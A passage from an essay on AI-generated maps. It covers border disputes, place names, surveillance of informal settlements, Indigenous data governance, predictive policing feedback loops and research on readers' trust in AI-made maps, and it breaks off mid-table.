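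DALL·E 2, the oldest model, drew much worse pictures. The researchers could not identify any landmark in a third of them, while every GPT Image 1 picture had at least one they could identify. Yet DALL·E 2 had the most variety by this formula. But when the researchers used a version of the measure that treats two churches as more alike than a church and an opera house, GPT Image 1.5, the newest model in the study, was the most varied on several settings. The review suggests that current training methods are likely to make models less diverse. The Vienna results are too mixed to show that, but they do show that a better picture can come with less variety.

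Kang and colleagues complained that generated maps varied too much, while the Vienna study found too little variation. Both complaints can be right because the acceptable amount of variation depends on what is being drawn. Wisconsin has one outline, so if four maps show different outlines, at least three are wrong. An artist drawing Vienna could reasonably choose any of its many landmarks, so maps of the city can differ without being wrong.

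A model that puts a cathedral in nearly every picture of Vienna isn't showing anything false, and people also think of a city's most famous building first. To call that default biased, we need to say what the right mix would be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their review that bias has to be measured against some reference. For Vienna, the reference could be where tourists go or what residents would choose to show, which would give different answers. The evidence is more worrying where a model replaces one place with another. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that text-to-image models often drift towards European or other globally familiar architecture, and suggests that a shortage of images of a place may be one reason.

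These studies tested pictures of places, but maps could have defaults of their own. Software that turns a place name into a location often favours larger or more populous places, so "Rome" will usually become the Italian capital. That guess is sensible for most users but wrong for someone in Rome, Georgia, who asks an agent for a map of nearby clinics and doesn't mention the state. Even if the software is very accurate overall, its mistakes will repeatedly affect residents of small places that share a name with a big one.

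### Disputed borders

A better model can learn Wisconsin's outline, but some territories have more than one official outline. On 25 September 2026 the Philippines published a new chart that included some of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Four days later China's foreign ministry called the chart illegal and invalid, according to a report for Chinese state television by 赵 and 张 (2026), *外交部：菲律宾公布的所谓“新版海图”非法、无效*.

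Suppose a teacher asks for a map of the region with each country in its own colour. However well the model draws, none of its options for the islands is neutral. It can give them the colour of the Philippines, China or another claimant. It could shade them as disputed, but that would contradict China's position that its sovereignty there is indisputable. Leaving them out would hide the dispute from the class.

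Researchers have studied what models write about disputed territory more closely than what they draw. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) put together 726 questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. Language models' answers about who owned a territory varied with the language of the question, so people in two neighbouring countries could ask the same thing and each get their own country's version as fact. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers favoured Ukraine on Crimea and, less firmly, Palestine on the West Bank, but were neutral on Transnistria, which broke away from Moldova.

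The company behind a model can also affect what it will draw. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) tested two image models with requests for pictures of Russia's war in Ukraine. The American model Midjourney answered every request. The Russian model Kandinsky refused 49% of them, including some that used the Kremlin's language of "liberation".

These older tests of text and pictures show that such choices can vary with the language and the developer, but we can't tell from them which border a model would draw in late 2026.

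If the prompt doesn't specify a border, the model will probably draw the most common one in its training images. Suppose 70% of the maps in those images give a territory to country A and 30% give it to country B. A model that reproduced these proportions would draw B's version for three users in ten. But if it treats borders the way GPT Image 1 treated Vienna's landmarks, nearly everyone will get A's version.

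A's version appears in the majority of images, but that may not match the view of most governments, most of the world's people or most of the territory's residents. A country whose publishers put more maps online would have more influence on the result. Older collections of training images drew very unevenly on different countries. Liu and colleagues report in their review that 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image-recognition software, came from the United States and 1% from China. Even a fair count of the world's maps would establish only which border is most common. Whether a map should show that border, the one that international law supports or the line that soldiers control is a political question.

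Some answers about disputed borders are still better than others. ChatGPT's position on Crimea agrees with resolutions of the UN General Assembly, and treating the Russian and Ukrainian claims as equal would also have meant taking a position. An atlas publisher that follows the General Assembly can state that rule, and critics can dispute it. An image model that repeats the most common version of a border gives readers no stated rule to dispute, and the person who requested the map may not know that there was a choice.

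### Names and languages

The chart dispute is also about names. One of the islands is Pag-asa to Filipinos, Zhongye Dao to the Chinese and Thitu in much English writing. A small map may not have room for all three names, and even if it does, someone has to decide which comes first.

A model also needs to write place names in the local language. *Going PLACES* (2026) asked people in the Global South to look for failures in image models, a practice called *red teaming*. Participants in Karnataka, in southern India, reported that a model could not produce a sign in Tulu or in Kannada, the state's official language. Others reported that a model had put the Taj Mahal, which is in Agra, in Delhi. The test involved street signs and city scenes, but a model that can't write Kannada on a sign is unlikely to do so on a map. A teacher who wants a map in Kannada may have to accept English names, and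 a hamlet with only a Kannada name may be left off.

Developers can fix illegible lettering with more examples and better models. Even a model that can write every script has to pick a language when the request doesn't name one. If it uses the language of the request, an English-speaking aid worker will get a map whose names local people might not recognise.

### When the drawing is flawless

Suppose an image model learns to draw every coastline and spell every name correctly. It would no longer produce "Venecky", a second Burkina Faso or a landlocked Nigeria. Readers would also lose some useful warnings, since a misspelled state is a good reason to distrust the rest of a map. (More convincing pictures also make it easier to fake satellite images. Hong (2026) reported in August that Google had withdrawn an AI image editor from Google Earth within a day, after users made taboo pictures of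 real places.)

A flawlessly drawn map can still show invented data. A model asked for a population map of Paraguay can get every district's border right and colour the districts at random. Sobczak and Gołębiowska partly attribute the tools' poor scores for data to their lack of a direct connection to reliable sources. Connecting a model to a population grid would base the colours on data, but the map would then repeat the grid's errors, such as placing the residents of small hamlets in the nearest town.

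Even a map with accurate data and coastlines depends on a choice of projection. On the Mercator projection, Africa and Greenland look about the same size, although Africa is 14 times larger. In September 2026 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution encouraging the use of Equal Earth, a projection that shows the continents at their true relative sizes. The resolution does not ban Mercator (Fortune, 2026). The African Union, which campaigns for the change, is also talking to technology companies and mapping providers.

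Even an accurately drawn Mercator map makes Africa look too small beside Greenland. The Equal Earth projection corrects the areas but distorts some shapes, because no flat map can preserve both everywhere. A teacher who knows this can ask for either projection, but most people who ask an AI model for a "world map" won't mention one, so the model's default will end up in their slides and school handouts.

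## Can being mapped harm the people who are mapped?

The informal settlement in the imaginary town lost $3,400 in aid because the model missed 40 of its 100 buildings. If a demolition department used the same map, the 40 households missing from it would be safer. Raising recall from 60% to 95% would then expose 35 more homes to demolition.

Satellites already photograph slums, but mapping them with AI makes the pictures searchable. An official looking for new shacks in an image of a whole city has to check it piece by piece and may never get to most of it. An AI detector turns the image into a list of locations, and comparing two years' lists shows which homes are new. The residents usually have no say in this. *Deep Learning for Slum Mapping in Remote Sensing Images* (2024), a review of research, notes that people in slums often don't know that researchers are studying them and have not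 given informed consent.

### Old satellite images in Mumbai

The best-documented harm comes from the use of satellite images, and AI is only beginning to play a part in it. *Seeing Settlements from Space* (Krishnan, 2025) describes how Indian cities use old images against the residents of informal settlements. In Mumbai, about 6.5 million people live in such settlements, 52% of the city's population. When the city clears one for a development project, families have a right to another home if they can prove they lived there before a cut-off date. Those who arrived before 2000 get the home free, and those who arrived later but before 2011 pay 250,000 rupees (about $3,100).

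Residents usually support their claims with documents such as electricity bills, which can take years to check. Since about 2010, officials have used satellite images as a shortcut to argue that a settlement did not exist at the cut-off date. Courts increasingly rely on the images too, often to reject residents' claims.

In 2021 Mumbai's city council planned to buy images going back to 1995, use machine learning to pick out individual dwellings in each, and run software to flag changes between years. The department that removes encroachments would receive the results.

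Krishnan found several ways this can go wrong. If the last image before the cut-off was taken in March 1999 and shows bare ground, a family could still have built a house there by December. Images from the 1990s are much coarser than current ones. A roof replaced after a fire will show up as a change, even though nobody has moved. The city does not share the images with residents, so they can't check them. Krishnan also asks whether the practice would be right even if it made no errors, since it bypasses a legal procedure that gives people time and a chance to object.

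Krishnan does not trace any particular demolition to an algorithm. Bhujbal (2026) reports in *BMC Approves AI, Drone, Satellite Tech To Detect Illegal Constructions And Encroachments* that in July 2026 the council was still telling its staff to develop an AI system for detecting illegal construction. A separate agency, the Slum Rehabilitation Authority, has an online platform where officials can compare satellite images from different dates, the Free Press Journal reports. The agency also plans to photograph slums every six months using AI and to remove new ones immediately, according to the Free Press Journal's *Mumbai*. So officials in Mumbai have used satellite images to deny people housing, and AI may let them do it faster and to more people.

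### Demolition notices in the Negev

The link between AI and demolition is more direct in Israel's Negev desert (Naqab in Arabic), where many Bedouin citizens live in villages that the state does not recognise. In February 2023 the Israel Land Authority issued 450 demolition notices there. Al Jazeera's *Israeli demolition of Palestinian Bedouin homes spike in Naqab* attributes the high number to an operation that used an AI system from the arms company Rafael to scan about 250,000 acres for new structures. *Israel Land Authority cracks down on bedouin Negev land encroachment*, an Israeli report by Yagna, also describes the use of AI and aerial scans to find unauthorised buildings.

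A notice does not mean that a house has been demolished, and the software was not the only cause of the notices. Huda Abu Obaid, who works for an Arab-Jewish organisation in the area, blamed both the technology and the new hard-line government. Politicians decide whether the houses that the software finds are legal, and the previous government had recognised three Bedouin villages in 2021.

The evidence from the occupied West Bank is weaker. In September 2025, the Israeli campaign group Peace Now's *The government is establishing a new enforcement unit* warned that a planned unit of the same authority "may" use its AI tools there. *Israel weaponises AI for West Bank demolitions* (2026), a Dominican Republic Post reprint of an Al Jazeera story, repeated a Turkish outlet's claim that the tool was already in use. The army and the company had not replied to questions. Israel was demolishing more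 than 1,000 Palestinian structures a year in the West Bank before it finished setting up the unit, so demolition on that scale does not depend on the new tools.

The same technique can be used to watch the people who are taking land. CNN worked with an American AI company to monitor new Israeli settler outposts in the West Bank, after two Israeli advocacy groups had counted 49 of them between October 2023 and December 2024. Most people would not call that a violation of the settlers' privacy, which suggests the objection to being mapped depends partly on what the map's users can do to the people on it.

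### Camps and single homes

*Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024) counts maps of informal settlements and refugee camps as sensitive. To show what residents could lose, it cites the eviction of 30,000 people from Kibera, in Nairobi, in 2018. However, the authorities wanted the land for a road, and nothing indicates that a map made with AI led to the eviction. For displaced people, the fear is that whoever drove them out could use a map to find them again. This fear is serious, but no such harm from GeoAI has been documented so far.

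Publishers can protect households by making a map less precise, for example by releasing totals for cells of 100 by 100 metres or shifting each point by a random distance. How well this works depends on the place. In a crowded settlement, a 100-metre cell may contain 200 homes, so it hides each family but still shows an eviction department where the settlement is. In farmland, a cell may contain only one house, so its total reveals that family's data.

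Shifting the points in the household surveys behind many wealth maps protects only the people who answered. A model trained on their answers also produces scores for villages that no interviewer visited, whose residents never had the chance to refuse. This matters little for one family when each score covers a cell 6 kilometres wide, but it would matter a great deal if someone published a score for each house.

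Li and Knoblauch (2026), in *Unbox Responsible GeoAI*, worry most about disasters, when relief workers collect phone records and images in a hurry and the usual safeguards tend to fail. They suggest *spatial k-anonymity*, publishing a location only if at least *k* people share it. They also show a language model identifying a street photograph as taken in Florida from clues such as the palm trees, the stucco and the flat ground. The model identified only the state, not the address, but someone who posts a picture of storm damage may not expect a machine to work out where it was taken. Li and Knoblauch argue from general principles and do not describe anyone whom a disaster map harmed in this way.

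### A contest to find sites in the Amazon

Land can be sensitive even where no houses are visible. OpenAI (2025) offered a first prize of $250,000 for using its models to find possible archaeological sites in the Amazon, mainly in Brazil. Contestants had to give the sites' coordinates. The judges awarded up to 20 points each for evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation, but no points for consulting the people who live there.

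The winning team in OpenAI's contest picked out 67 patches of forest, each about a square mile, according to *Where should archaeologists dig next* (Ravindranath, 2025). Brazil's Indigenous ministry had demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until it explained its aims. OpenAI replied that it was following local laws and that all the data was already public. A judge added that the data did not cover any areas known to contain uncontacted groups.

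Maps made only from public data can still cause harm. A laser scan of the forest floor may have been online for years without anyone noticing an old earthwork in it. Once a contestant publishes the coordinates, looters know where to go. The assurance about uncontacted groups is also limited, because it can only cover groups that somebody knows about.

Regattieri (2025), in *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, reports that the Society of Brazilian Archaeology also objected. The society said the contest bypassed the national heritage institute, whose approval Brazilian law requires for any project that locates archaeological remains. Regattieri contrasts the contest with Amazônia Revelada, a project that uses the same kind of laser scans but works with local communities and has the institute's recognition.

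These reports describe fears of damage but no looted site or unwanted visit, and the winners told Ravindranath that they had no plans yet to go to the 67 patches. But the people living nearby complained that strangers had decided what to look for on their land without asking them, and that complaint doesn't depend on any damage being done.

### Rundstrom's argument about categories

The geographer Robert Rundstrom argued in 1995 that even a well-meant map can distort what Indigenous people know about a place. He was writing about geographic information systems (GIS), the software that stores places as points, lines and areas with a table of facts attached. He thought GIS suited a Western idea of knowledge and clashed with many Indigenous ones. It records separate objects, while a community may understand a place through its relationships with other places and beings. It is poorly suited to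 representing knowledge that doesn't come from observation, or time that runs in cycles. It also makes information easy to pass on, while some communities restrict who may know certain things. Rundstrom concluded that GIS could not incorporate such knowledge without diminishing it.

A people might hold a ceremony at a spring whose story only certain elders may tell. In a GIS, the spring might become a point labelled "spring, religious use". The entry omits the story that makes the place important and shows strangers a location the elders might have preferred to keep private.

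Machine learning makes the problem of categories worse. Someone using a GIS can add a category or write a note, but a standard detector has to assign everything to one of the classes it learned. If those classes are "water", "forest" and "archaeological site", it may label a place where people still hold ceremonies as an archaeological site, as if it were no longer in use.

Some critics think Rundstrom drew the contrast too sharply. *Rundstrom (1995) GIS, Indigenous Peoples, and Epistemological Diversity*, a post from a university seminar, points out that he overlooked Indigenous maps that show terrain and connections between places much as a GIS does. The Indigenous cartographer Annita Lucchesi replies more substantially in a 2020 article, whose abstract appears in the course notes *Week 15*. Lucchesi treats Indigenous cultures as scientifically rigorous in themselves, so outside cartographers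 can learn from them. Lucchesi also proposes that research in Indigenous communities follow their own diplomatic protocols and respect their sovereignty over data.

Some Native American tribes keep their own databases and have limited access by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes, because of its history of trying to assimilate them. The geographer Laura Smith credits this observation to several scholars, including Rundstrom. She also warns that GIS can reinforce existing power relations even in projects meant to include local people.

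These replies answer only part of Rundstrom's argument. A tribe that controls its own database still has to reduce the spring to a point and a label if it records it. But its members can choose the label, leave out the story, or not enter the spring at all. The loss Rundstrom described is easier to accept when the people who know the place decide what to give up and what they want in return.

### What CARE would ask of a model

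The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant to make that kind of control a general rule. They grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana and were first formally published in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020). Their definition of Indigenous data includes information about a people's lands, even if a government or another outside body collected it. A satellite image of a people's forest therefore counts, although nobody from the community took it or appears in it.

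Carroll and colleagues do not discuss satellite models in particular, but it is fairly clear what the principles would mean for a company that wants to train one on such images, say to find old earthworks:

| Principle | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Give the people the map and the model in a form they can use, for example to protect the sites from loggers. |
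| Authority to control | Ask their governing body whether to train the model at all, what it may look for, and how much detail to publish. |
| Responsibility | Build a lasting relationship, work in the people's language, and help them gain the skills to check and run the model. |
| Ethics | Let the people judge the possible harms, including later uses such as prospecting for minerals. |

The second row is the most demanding. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* states that this authority extends to lands and territories. Permission has to come before training, because a company can delete an image on request but can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it.

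Asking people before mapping them is feasible for a model of one forest. But Carroll and colleagues estimate that there are more than 370 million Indigenous people, with over 5,000 cultures, and a building detector for a whole continent might cover the lands of hundreds of those cultures. Asking everyone first could take years, and a vaccination team would have no map in the meantime. A publisher could more easily offer to blur or remove an area when a people asks, as Google already does on its own initiative for conflict zones. This would give communities some authority over the published map, but not over the model's training.

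CARE is also a set of principles, not a law. Regattieri connects it to Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty Brazil has signed, and to the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Carroll and colleagues themselves call for more research on putting the principles into practice, especially for existing databases.

### Crime maps that feed themselves

Some groups suffer from appearing on a map too often. Police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and they send patrols there. *FairSense* (2025) cites a survey in which more than 70% of police agencies reported using predictive crime maps. PredPol, a well-known product, used a model like those for earthquakes, in which each event raises the chance of another nearby.

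The comparison between crime and earthquakes fails because the data are collected differently. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a simple explanation that there are seismographs everywhere, so a quake is recorded wherever it happens. Many offences, such as carrying a knife or drugs, are recorded only if an officer is there to find them. Police use a map made with data from past patrols to direct new patrols, which then produce more data for the map.

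In a simple example of the loop, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police begin with 60 records from district A and 40 from district B. Each day the patrol goes to the district with more records on the map and finds 10 offences. After ten days A has 160 records and B still has 40, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. If residents in each district also report five offences a day, the totals are 210 and 90, and A's share is 70%.

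*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves that this kind of loop occurs in a mathematical model of such a system. As in the example, crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. The paper also shows that a police force can stop the loop by changing which records go into the software, without altering the software itself.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) measured the feedback loop in predictive policing in a simulation of Baltimore. When the algorithms used records of all crimes, they commonly over-policed only Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood. When they used records of aggravated assault alone, they repeatedly over-policed Downtown and Blair-Edison as well. The choice of records therefore affected which residents were over-policed.

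In the same study, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, in which officers concentrate on places with many past crimes. A city that gave up the software and went back to hotspots might therefore treat its residents less fairly. However, the predictive system's bias grew faster in most scenarios, so a short trial could make it look better than it would be after several years.

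The simulation itself is also open to objection, because its designers have to assume how much extra crime a patrol will discover, and the strength of the loop depends on that assumption. Real patrols may also deter crime, as police departments hope, in which case recorded crime in a heavily patrolled district could fall. Evidence from real systems is suggestive but not conclusive. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that predictions were often many times higher in American neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. To show that the loop caused this disparity, researchers would need to follow the predictions, patrols and records over time and compare them with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey of victims.

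### When residents disagree

Individual consent is hard to apply to a map. A patient can refuse a medical trial without stopping anyone else from joining, but a settlement is either on the map or not. If every resident had a veto, one objector could keep a clinic from finding everyone else, and if one resident's agreement were enough, that person could expose the whole settlement.

Mumbai's cut-off dates can give neighbours opposite interests in the same image. A family that came in 1998 and has lost its papers would benefit from a clear image showing its house in 1999, while the family next door, who came in 2013, would be better off with no image at all. Krishnan suggests that cities use old images to plan housing instead of only to punish people. That would remove much of the conflict, but residents can't make that change by voting on a map.

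Under CARE, peoples make the decision through their governing bodies. Carroll and colleagues think the principles could help other communities too, but they do not say what should happen when members disagree. An informal settlement may have no governing body that everyone accepts, and its most prominent spokesman may be a landlord whose tenants disagree with him.

When everyone faces much the same risk, as with publishing the names of lanes, a majority seems entitled to decide. Its claim is much weaker when most people benefit but a few could lose their homes. Those few should then have a strong say, but probably not a veto, because other people could die in a cholera outbreak if there is no map.

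Residents can often avoid the choice by agreeing to a less detailed map. A health ministry deciding where to put a clinic needs to know roughly how many people live in a settlement, but it doesn't need the outline of each house or the year it first appeared. An ambulance service does need to find individual houses, but it can use a map that it doesn't share with the demolition department, provided that residents have some reason to believe it won't be shared.

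A government with its own satellite images can map people without asking them. Those people would gain more from a right to see the images and challenge them before demolition begins than from a right to consent to the map.

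## Do readers trust maps more than they should, and does AI change this?

Courts in Mumbai have rejected families' housing claims based on old satellite images. A judge who does this without asking how small a house the image could show trusts it too much. Many cartographers think people trust maps in general too much, and S. W. Boggs was already writing about this "cartohypnosis" in 1947.

In *Situating Trust in Cartography*, the geographer Prestby defines trust in a map as a reader's willingness to rely on what it shows because they expect it to be accurate and unbiased. A map is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Readers therefore trust a map too much if they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. To show that they do, a researcher has to measure both how much readers trust the map and how accurate it is, but most studies of map trust have measured only the readers' trust.

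### Five reasons why people might trust maps

Cartographers had often claimed that people trust maps but had rarely tested the claim. Prestby collected their explanations for this trust, sorted them into five groups, and looked for psychological theories that might support each one. Most of these theories involve mental shortcuts, which let people judge something quickly without examining it.

| Maps seem | Why | Mental shortcut |
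|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Government agencies and other experts made most of the well-known maps of the last century. | Experts are usually right. |
| Objective | Maps appear to come straight from measurements, and they rarely show gaps or doubts. | One good quality makes the rest look good (the *halo effect*). |
| Realistic | Readers recognise the coastlines, and many maps include satellite images. | Seeing is believing. |
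| Ubiquitous | People use maps on their phones all the time. | Familiar things seem more trustworthy (the *mere exposure effect*). |
| Useful | Maps show things that nobody can see from the ground. | The halo effect again, and seeing is believing. |

A little evidence supports some of these reasons. Prestby cites a 2019 study of the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze, in which people tended to have more trust in the app they used more. Familiarity may have created that trust, but people may also use an app more because they already trust it.

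Judging a map by its official look can be reasonable. For much of the twentieth century, a map that looked official had usually come from an agency with strict checks and a reputation to lose. Readers who trusted the look were indirectly relying on those checks, so much of the map's authority was justified, even if they never investigated it.

The shortcuts mislead readers when the qualities they notice no longer indicate the qualities that matter. Case, Prestby and Gartner point out in *Elements of Trust in Maps* (2025) that a scale bar and a north arrow may instantly suggest a "good" map to some readers, whether or not they suit the projection. They also observe that AI imitates styles convincingly. An image model can draw a scale bar without measuring any distance. The AI tools that Sobczak and Gołębiowska tested did better at layout than at data, so a reader who judges by appearance will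 tend to overrate their maps.

Case and colleagues also argue that people trust the shared geographical facts behind a map, much as they trust a dictionary. Readers don't suspect a mapmaker of inventing the shape of Iowa, because mapmakers take it from existing surveys. This is a good reason to trust the outlines on an agent's map, but not those in a picture from an image model. The two can look alike, and readers may not know which kind they are looking at.

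### Does adding a map make a story more believable?

Prestby says it remains unclear whether his five reasons are valid. Many of the arguments he collected date from the last century, before people had navigation apps or social media. Hipps and Nelson, in *Framework for Understanding Elements of Map Trust*, reviewed 32 papers on trust in maps and other visualisations. Only nine were empirical studies of trust, and almost all the influences on trust that the papers proposed were untested.

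If maps have a special authority, people should believe a claim more readily when a map accompanies it. Case and colleagues found only one study, by Sebastian Meier in 2017, that had compared maps with other media. Readers in that study rated news stories with maps as more credible than stories with other graphics or with text alone, but the differences were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them.

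A newer experiment also failed to find an effect. Jang, Prestby and Pacheco, in *Effects of Modality of Misinformation and Debunking on Message Credibility*, showed 317 people a false news story about a fire in Central Park. Each person saw the text alone, with a photograph taken from the ground, or with a satellite map. The researchers expected the satellite map to make the story most credible, because it would look both real and official, but it made no significant difference. They also tested two shortcuts, "seeing is believing" and "experts are usually right", and found no significant evidence that either one linked the story's format to how much people believed it.

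Half of the experiment tested the effect of corrections. Participants who went on to read an article debunking the story believed it less, both immediately and four to seven days later. Among those who saw no correction, belief faded more over those days if the story had come with a photograph or map than if it had been text alone. If anything, the theory of map authority predicts the opposite. Prestby and colleagues (2026) later published the work in a journal as *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*.

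These results don't prove that maps have no special effect. Only about 106 people saw each version of the Central Park story, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested a single, rather sensational topic, and the researchers acknowledge that participants didn't read the story as people normally read news. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Maps as a double-edged trustworthiness elevator for climate (mis)information on social media*, argue that maps can persuade readers of social media posts and that people can misuse this to spread false claims. The safest conclusion is that any extra credibility a map gives a news story is probably modest and may depend on the topic.

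Comparing maps with other media also can't show whether people trust maps too much. If readers believed 60% of false stories with or without a map, the map would have no effect on belief, but the readers would still be too trusting. If people trusted maps more than text, they might be right to, because maps might contain fewer errors.

### What makes a map look reliable

The evidence that a map's design affects trust is somewhat better. In 2012, the cartographer Ian Muehlenhaus compared four styles of map and found that people most trusted the one that looked scientific and official. Maps in this style had several layers of data and the usual extras, such as a scale, a legend and a list of sources, and nothing on them stood out strongly. This fits Harley's view that austere design conveys authority. But Muehlenhaus varied many features at once, so his experiment doesn't show which mattered.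 This matters because a list of sources is a fairly good reason to trust a map, and a better one than a scale bar.

Griffin (2020) reports in *Trustworthy maps* that a large share of the persuasive online maps Muehlenhaus studied used the authoritative style. Case and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people trusted visualisations, including maps, more when they found them more beautiful. With AI, an amateur can now get an official-looking or beautiful map by typing a request. Until recently, they had to learn some cartography first and might have picked up good habits on the way.

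Readers also care who made the map. Evan Peck and colleagues asked rural Pennsylvanians to rank ten visualisations, two of them maps, by how useful they were, and then revealed the sources. Just under half of the participants changed their rankings. A New York Times map went up among more liberal participants and down among conservatives. More than a quarter kept their rankings because they thought the data were objective whatever the source. One reader can therefore trust a map too much while another trusts the same map too little.

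Personal experience can also make readers doubt a map that looks convincing. Griffin describes two geographers, Jerry Shannon and Kyle Walker, whose maps went viral. Some readers became suspicious when a map didn't match what they knew of a place, either because the data were messy or because they had misunderstood what the dots meant. Local knowledge therefore offers some protection, but it can't help an aid worker reading a map of a district she has never visited.

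### The MAPTRUST scale

Peck and colleagues asked about usefulness, while Meier asked about credibility. Neither is quite the same as trust, since someone can believe a map and still not want to risk anything on it. Prestby (2024), in *Measuring trust in maps*, criticized researchers for using inconsistent and untested measures, and developed the MAPTRUST scale to replace them.

Participants in a MAPTRUST study rate a map on 12 adjectives. Prestby chose the adjectives with the help of exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together. If people who call a map accurate also tend to call it reliable, the two ratings probably reflect the same underlying attitude. A rating that varies independently of the others probably measures something else, so a researcher can drop it. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), who studied how showing uncertainty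 on a map affects trust, say the scale covers qualities such as accuracy, dependability and reliability.

A shared scale lets researchers compare results from different studies, which was hardly possible before. But MAPTRUST measures what readers think of a map, so a skilful forgery could score highly. To find out whether readers are too trusting, researchers would need to use the scale on maps with known errors. They would also need to watch what people do with a map, because questionnaire answers may not predict whether someone would rely on it to drive across a desert.

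### What 46 people said about AI

Thummerer (2025) asked readers directly about AI in a 2023 online survey, reported in the Technical University of Vienna thesis *Map Transparency and Trustworthiness*. The 46 participants, 40 of them from Austria, looked at three ordinary maps of forest cover in the European Union, Austria's energy imports, and refugees from Ukraine, which Thummerer had made from official data. They rated their trust in each map's numbers, its sources and the mapmaker's competence on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were between 3.76 and 4.33, so these readers were fairly trusting from the start.

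Thummerer then showed them each map again with a text explaining where the data came from and why the mapmaker had chosen particular colours and symbols. The participants rated how their trust had changed, with 3 meaning no change and 5 meaning an increase. The averages ranged from 3.52 to 4.15, and trust in the sources rose most on every map. When Thummerer asked which parts of the text had helped, most answers mentioned the information about sources.

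The survey had no comparison group that saw the maps twice without the text, so part of the rise in trust may have come from seeing them again. People who have just read a long explanation may also feel they ought to say it helped. All of the sources were real, but a made-up note naming the same agencies might have raised trust just as much, and a language model can write one in seconds.

At the end of the survey, Thummerer asked participants whether their trust in the maps would change if an AI had created them. Of the 46 participants, 34 said their trust would fall, 12 said it would stay the same, and none said it would rise.

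This is a useful first indication, but it has serious limits. Thummerer recruited acquaintances, who probably knew more about science and cartography than the general public does. Thummerer also describes the question as more of a rhetorical one, with yes as the expected answer, and partly meant to make people think about AI. Participants had no AI-made map in front of them, so they were guessing how they would react.

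The question also left "created by an artificial intelligence" undefined. The phrase could mean an image model's picture, an agent's plot of official statistics, or a map of buildings that a detector found, and someone might sensibly trust one of these and not another. In 2023, most people would probably have thought of a picture, and distrusting it would have been reasonable. Even in early 2025, ChatGPT gave Thummerer a map of Austria whose outline looked right at first glance, but most of the cities were in the wrong places and many names were misspelled or unreadable. Image models have improved since then, and people's opinions of AI maps may have changed with them.

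### Can readers tell which maps AI made?

Distrusting AI maps protects readers only if they can recognise such maps. Karsznia, Çöltekin and Sundstedt (2025), in *Can naive and expert users spot the difference*, tested whether 17 people with no training in cartography and 16 trained cartographers could do so. The maps showed settlements at a reduced scale. Human cartographers had chosen which settlements to keep on some maps, and machine-learning models had chosen on the others. In the final task, participants judged who had made the selection on a scale from 1 (definitely a human) to 5 (definitely a machine).

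*Cartographic generalization of settlement representations* (Karsznia, Çöltekin and Sundstedt, 2024) describes a pilot study with six people. According to the first results, neither group of participants could tell the AI's maps from the human ones, and both considered the AI's maps as good or better. Two of the machine-learning methods kept the pattern of settlements about as well as a professional atlas did, while a decision tree, a simpler method, did worst. Because quality depended on the method, a reader who knew only that "AI" had made a map would have learned little about how good it was.

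The main experiment had only 33 participants, and its short published summary gives no scores, so larger studies may find that experts can sometimes tell AI maps from human ones. The task was also low-risk, because the models could only choose among real settlements, not invent them. If their choices were as good as a cartographer's, nobody lost anything by failing to notice them, and a reader who trusted the human map but rejected the AI one would have been mistaken.

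Image models are riskier, though readers can still catch many of their errors, at least in places they know. The Map Room's *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters and AI-Generated Maps* (2026) quotes a complaint about an insurance company whose AI-generated map of Belgium had two Namurs and put the Flemish city of Ghent in Wallonia. Even a commission of the International Cartographic Association that specialises in map design shared AI-generated maps with serious errors, including a map of the United States with two Ohios. The people behind the maps acknowledged that the maps contained errors but kept posting them without a warning. Geography enthusiasts will notice a second Ohio, but most would probably miss a misplaced district boundary in Chad.

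Better drawing could make this worse, according to one theory about how people read maps. *Uncertainty and Trust in Geovisual Analytics with Heuristics in Mind* (Hipps and Nelson, 2026) describes research by Ly Toong Yi that applies "truth-default theory" to maps. The theory holds that people believe a map until something about it looks odd, then think harder and trust it less. If that is right, a map with flawless lettering gives readers one less prompt to check its figures. Hipps and Nelson note that few experiments have measured how mental shortcuts like this affect trust in maps, so there is little direct evidence so far.

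### Distrusting the label and believing the map

Most of Thummerer's participants said that they would trust an AI map less, while the readers in Karsznia and colleagues' experiment liked AI maps at least as much as human-made ones. These findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Thummerer asked about "maps created by AI" as a category, and people answered with their opinion of AI. The readers in the other experiment judged particular maps by what they saw, without knowing who had made them. Someone who says they would trust an AI map less may still accept one that isn't labelled as AI-made.

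A reader can be wary of AI-made maps and still fail to recognise one. Most of the Swiss cartographers whom Affolter and colleagues interviewed had concerns about relying on AI-generated maps, yet as a group they had trouble telling individual AI-made tiles from real ones. Thummerer also points out that the survey's finding on AI applies only when readers know that an AI made the map. If only some AI maps are labelled, readers might even take a missing label as a sign that a person made the map, and trust it more.

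An invented example shows how little protection a general distrust of AI may give. A relief worker receives 100 maps. AI made 50 of them, of which 15 are badly wrong, and people made the other 50, of which 5 are badly wrong. She could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Maps she uses | Bad maps among them | Good maps she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every map | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0 |
| Refuse maps labelled as AI, when all 50 have labels | 50 | 5 (10%) | 35 |
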